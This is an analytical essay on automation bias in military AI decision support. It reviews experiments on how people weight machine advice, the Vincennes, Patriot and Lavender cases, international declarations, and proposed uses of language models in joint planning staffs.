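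A better test would give each officer three advisers that are right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, and reveal the correct answer after every round. An officer who is right 77% of the time on her own should learn to follow the 90% adviser and ignore the other two. If she follows all three equally, she isn't calibrated, even if she rarely switches her answer.

### How people learn from a machine's errors

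*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reports a test similar to this one, though with numerical estimates and 89 civilians. Participants watched a field of blue and orange dots and estimated the share of each colour. They then saw a recommendation, gave a second estimate and learned the true figure. The recommendations began within 1.5 percentage points of the truth, became much less accurate for 20 rounds, and then recovered.

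The best weight to give such advice follows from the size of the errors. If *w* is the weight of advice, and the errors of the person and the adviser are independent and average zero, the average squared error of the final estimate is (1 − *w*)²*V* + *w*²*U*. Here *V* is the average squared error of her own estimates and *U* that of the advice. This is smallest when:

*w* = *V* / (*V* + *U*)

The best weights below are estimates because Love and colleagues report average errors, not squared ones. The estimates assume that participants' errors followed a bell curve.

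| | Average error before advice | Average error of advice | Best weight (estimated) | Actual weight | Average error after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accurate advice** | 3.06 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 1.58 |
| **Inaccurate advice** | 2.91 | 5.00 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 2.75 |
| **Accurate again** | 2.75 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 1.79 |

Participants gave about the right weight to bad advice but far too little to good advice. When the quality of the advice changed, they adjusted that weight in the right direction, but not nearly far enough. Most averaged their own estimate with the recommendation in a fairly steady proportion. Copying the accurate advice would have halved their remaining error.

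Their trust did not fully recover either. Participants relied less on the advice at the end, and the improvement in their own estimates seems too small to explain this. It lowered the best weight for the advice only from about 0.95 to 0.94, and the final estimates participants gave after seeing the advice were worse than at the start. Love and colleagues suggest that trust did not fully recover because one wild recommendation disproves the belief that an adviser is always close to the truth, while even an erratic adviser is sometimes accurate.

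The exact weights deserve some caution, since about a quarter of the responses implied a weight below 0 or above 1, which the researchers attributed partly to imprecise mouse movements. A task with coloured dots is also very different from one with a radar screen. Still, the result suggests that feedback alone may not calibrate trust. Participants had immediate and perfect feedback on every round, and they still left much of the benefit of good advice unused.

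### Remedies, tested and borrowed

Armies could show officers a system's test record, let them practise with a system that fails, make them record their own judgement before seeing the advice, or tell them how their decisions turned out. Experiments on military personnel have tried only simplified versions of showing the test record and recording a judgement first. The case for practising with failures and for feedback on decisions rests on evidence from civilians and accidents.

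The cadets' response to a sentence about testing suggests that officers would use a test record, but they would need more detail than that sentence gave, such as how often a "hostile" label is right in today's weather and with today's mix of aircraft. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper, proposes that the US military certify systems before awarding contracts, so that it knows where each can be trusted and where it is likely to fail. Certification would supply these figures if the tests were realistic, but tests of the Navy's Aegis air-defence system in the 1980s were not. Crews could work out the general direction, timing and type of the test threats beforehand, according to a government audit described in *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024).

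Practice with failures should counter the habit Kahn and colleagues describe among drivers, who can start to misuse driver-assistance software after only a few encounters and, if they use a capable system first, may carry their trust over to a worse one. But trainees can also learn too much distrust if they see failures too often. Suppose a system is right 98% of the time, but instructors make it fail in one round out of five so that trainees see enough errors. An officer who is right 85% of the time would learn to overrule it, although in real use she should nearly always follow it. Instructors would need to tell her the true rate, and the lingering distrust in Love and colleagues' experiment suggests that she might not fully believe them.

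*Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making* (Humr and Canan, 2024) is the nearest test with military participants of whether recording a judgement first makes people think. The participants were 43 students at a graduate school for military officers and 149 paid online workers. Each acted as an imagery analyst and saw 21 pictures that an AI had supposedly labelled. Half had to agree or disagree with each label, while the rest only acknowledged it. All participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to delegate the decision to AI in future.

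The participants who had to agree or disagree were more willing to delegate. The AI was right only 48% of the time, though nobody told them this, so a step that seemed to require scrutiny made them readier to hand the decision to a poor system. Humr and Canan argue that the question changed what participants thought and didn't just record it. If the other participants had silently made the same judgments, both groups should have chosen to delegate equally often, but for most of the waiting times in the experiment they did not.

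Participants in that study judged the AI's answer after seeing it, rather than first writing down their own. The evidence for answering first comes from civilians. In the face-matching experiment described earlier, holding back the advice reduced over-reliance but also led people to disregard more correct advice. By the benchmark, holding back advice helps an officer who is more accurate than her software and harms one who is less accurate.

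Feedback on outcomes is hardest to provide in war. If an officer approves 60 recommended strikes and rejects 40, her army may later examine the 60 sites, but it is much less likely to find out whether the other 40 targets were genuine. She can then learn that she trusted the software too much, but hardly ever that she trusted it too little. Even with good feedback, officers may draw the wrong conclusion. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people blamed themselves for an AI's mistakes and kept relying on it.

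### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew were fighting Iranian boats, and the decision to fire came about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar. The official investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had supplied accurate data showing the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker might.

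Writers have used the case to support opposite conclusions. Kahn and colleagues treat it as an example of bias against automation, while an article from the Stanley Center claims that Aegis misidentified the airliner and the crew trusted it too much. The Stanley Center account conflicts with the investigation's findings. But Kahn and colleagues make the crew's choice sound clearer than it was, since the crew may never have understood what Aegis was showing them.

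Ding traces the confusion to the display, which had no indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to compare altitudes from different moments, in their heads or on scratch pads, during a battle. An engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had pushed for such an indicator in the 1970s and ended up screaming at his boss about it. Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number and assigned its old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. If so, crew members who asked about the old number would have received the Navy aircraft's data.

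Training officers to trust a machine would not help those who misread its display, because they have not weighed its advice and rejected it. A climb indicator or an alert about changed track numbers might help. Experiments miss this kind of failure when they give the advice in one sentence that nobody could misunderstand.

### The Patriots

In 2003 Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between these incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Ding notes that the three cases were a quarter of the system's 12 engagements in the war. A British inquiry found that the crew who fired on the Tornado had about one minute to decide.

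This looks much more like automation bias. In some of the incidents, a human confirmed the engagement of a misidentified aircraft. But the Army had done much to produce this behaviour. Its guidance made automatic engagement the default mode, and critics found that its training favoured rote drills over judgement. According to Kahn and colleagues, crews became biased towards "trusting the system without question". The Navy used similar technology in Aegis but expected sailors to make more of the identifications themselves.

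The default had a rationale because a crew has very little time to stop a ballistic missile. The benchmark also helps explain why the crews deferred. A crew member who can't check the identification is guessing, so her *h* is 50%, and under the formula she should follow any adviser that does better than chance. But the crews did know that almost everything in the sky was friendly, which was a strong reason to doubt an alarm.

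The Army already knew from exercises that the Patriot's identification equipment performed poorly. After the war, it began the Patriot Vigilance Project to study whether crews were alert enough. The researchers reviewed 20 years of the system's development and warned against blaming the operators too much. Ding argues more broadly that contractors and procurement officials build many safety problems into software long before a crew sees it. His account doesn't rule out automation bias, and a badly designed system is most dangerous when its users also trust it too much.

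### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation of Israel's use of Lavender. Lamensch, in *AI at War*, summarises their claim that people often approved Lavender's suggestions in under 20 seconds. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, adds that the check reportedly consisted of confirming that the target was male.

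The facts remain in dispute. The Israeli military has replied that critics should consider the wider targeting process, in which it verifies targets as it would without AI. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation, think the early reports of decisions made within seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. Wolf uses the reported process only as an illustration and takes no position on whether it happened.

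If the report is right, the 20 seconds spent on each name is a poor measure of how much the analysts trusted Lavender. Checking 37,000 names at that speed takes about 206 hours of work, while ten minutes each would take nearly 6,200. A commander who sets the number of analysts and the deadline has largely decided how closely they can look, whatever they think of the software. Analysts told to check only a person's sex would also be following instructions. If 3,700 of the names were mistakes and a tenth of those were women, that check would catch 370 mistakes and pass the other 3,330, however much the analysts distrusted Lavender.

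Wolf argues that an army can take precautions long before an operator sees a name, when it decides whom it may lawfully attack, how to separate targets from other people, and which features to use. For example, it could raise the score at which the program flags somebody. The program would then miss more militants but should also flag fewer civilians. Such changes improve the advice and let the army rely less on a tired operator at the end of the process.

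### What a short experiment cannot reproduce

These cases suggest that survey results will only partly carry over to operations. The West Point cadets decided alone, and nobody ordered them to use automatic mode or set them a quota of targets. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army tells its personnel to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with decisions made at senior levels, not individual bias. They suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory.

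Fatigue and boredom are just as hard to reproduce in an experiment. Paul Scharre, a specialist in autonomous weapons, told Breaking Defense that it was unreasonable to expect a person to do nothing 99% of the time and then leap in. If the adviser in the aircraft task had been right 98% of the time, about four in five participants would have seen no error in ten rounds. To measure whether officers catch rare mistakes, researchers would need to watch them for whole shifts, preferably including the last hours of the night.

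A comparison between advice under two labels may still hold in operations, even if time pressure raises reliance on both. The measured rates, such as how often cadets accepted wrong advice, are much less likely to hold.

### Official rules

Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the US-sponsored Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy by October 2024. As quoted by Kahn and colleagues, it calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limits, partly to reduce the risk of automation bias. A May 2025 draft text from the United Nations group on lethal autonomous weapons calls for measures to detect, correct or mitigate that bias as far as possible.

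These are sensible aims, but neither passage sets a standard that an officer must meet. An army could claim to have followed the first by giving an hour's lecture. Instructors could set a measurable standard by running an exercise with known answers and counting how often each officer follows right and wrong advice that contradicts her own judgement. They could repeat the exercise whenever the software changes. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users, and say that some systems may need requalification. When Tesla changed its driver-assistance software in 2023 to discourage misuse, by contrast, drivers received an optional written summary and no training.

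The law of war also imposes a duty that doesn't depend on the source of the advice. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. What is feasible depends partly on time and staff, so an army that speeds up its targeting can make proper checks harder. Training individual officers will not solve that problem. Requiring a human to approve each attack will not solve it either, since humans approved some of the Patriot's mistakes.

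### Language models on the staff

Large language models are now beginning to offer a different kind of advice. *Trust but Verify* (Perry, 2026), a study by an Air Force officer, lists possible uses for them at every stage of joint planning. A model could summarise orders and intelligence, propose courses of action, play the enemy in a wargame, build tables comparing plans, and draft annexes and situation reports. It could also argue against a plan when junior staff are reluctant to contradict a general.

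Perry suggests treating a model like a junior lieutenant and judging it on character, competence and control. Control means that commanders can understand, check and override the model. He scores existing models with a weighted set of published benchmarks. The scores may help an army choose a model, but they don't measure how officers use one. No published experiment appears to have tested whether officers catch a language model's mistakes in real staff work.

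The benchmark formula is awkward to apply here because a campaign plan isn't a choice between two answers and has no simple accuracy rate, but parts of the work can still be scored. Researchers could take a model's summary of a long order, change one deadline and remove one restriction, then count how many staff officers find each error. For comparison, they could give other officers the same summary under a captain's name. The missing restriction would probably be harder to find because nothing on the page would look wrong. Officers would have to read the original order, which the summary was supposed to save them from doing.

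A particular risk is that the planner and the model share an error. Perry envisages models that generate courses of action from objectives and constraints that planners set. If a planner wrongly tells the model that a bridge can carry tanks, every option it produces may depend on that bridge. The model's agreement with her plan would then be no evidence that the bridge will hold.
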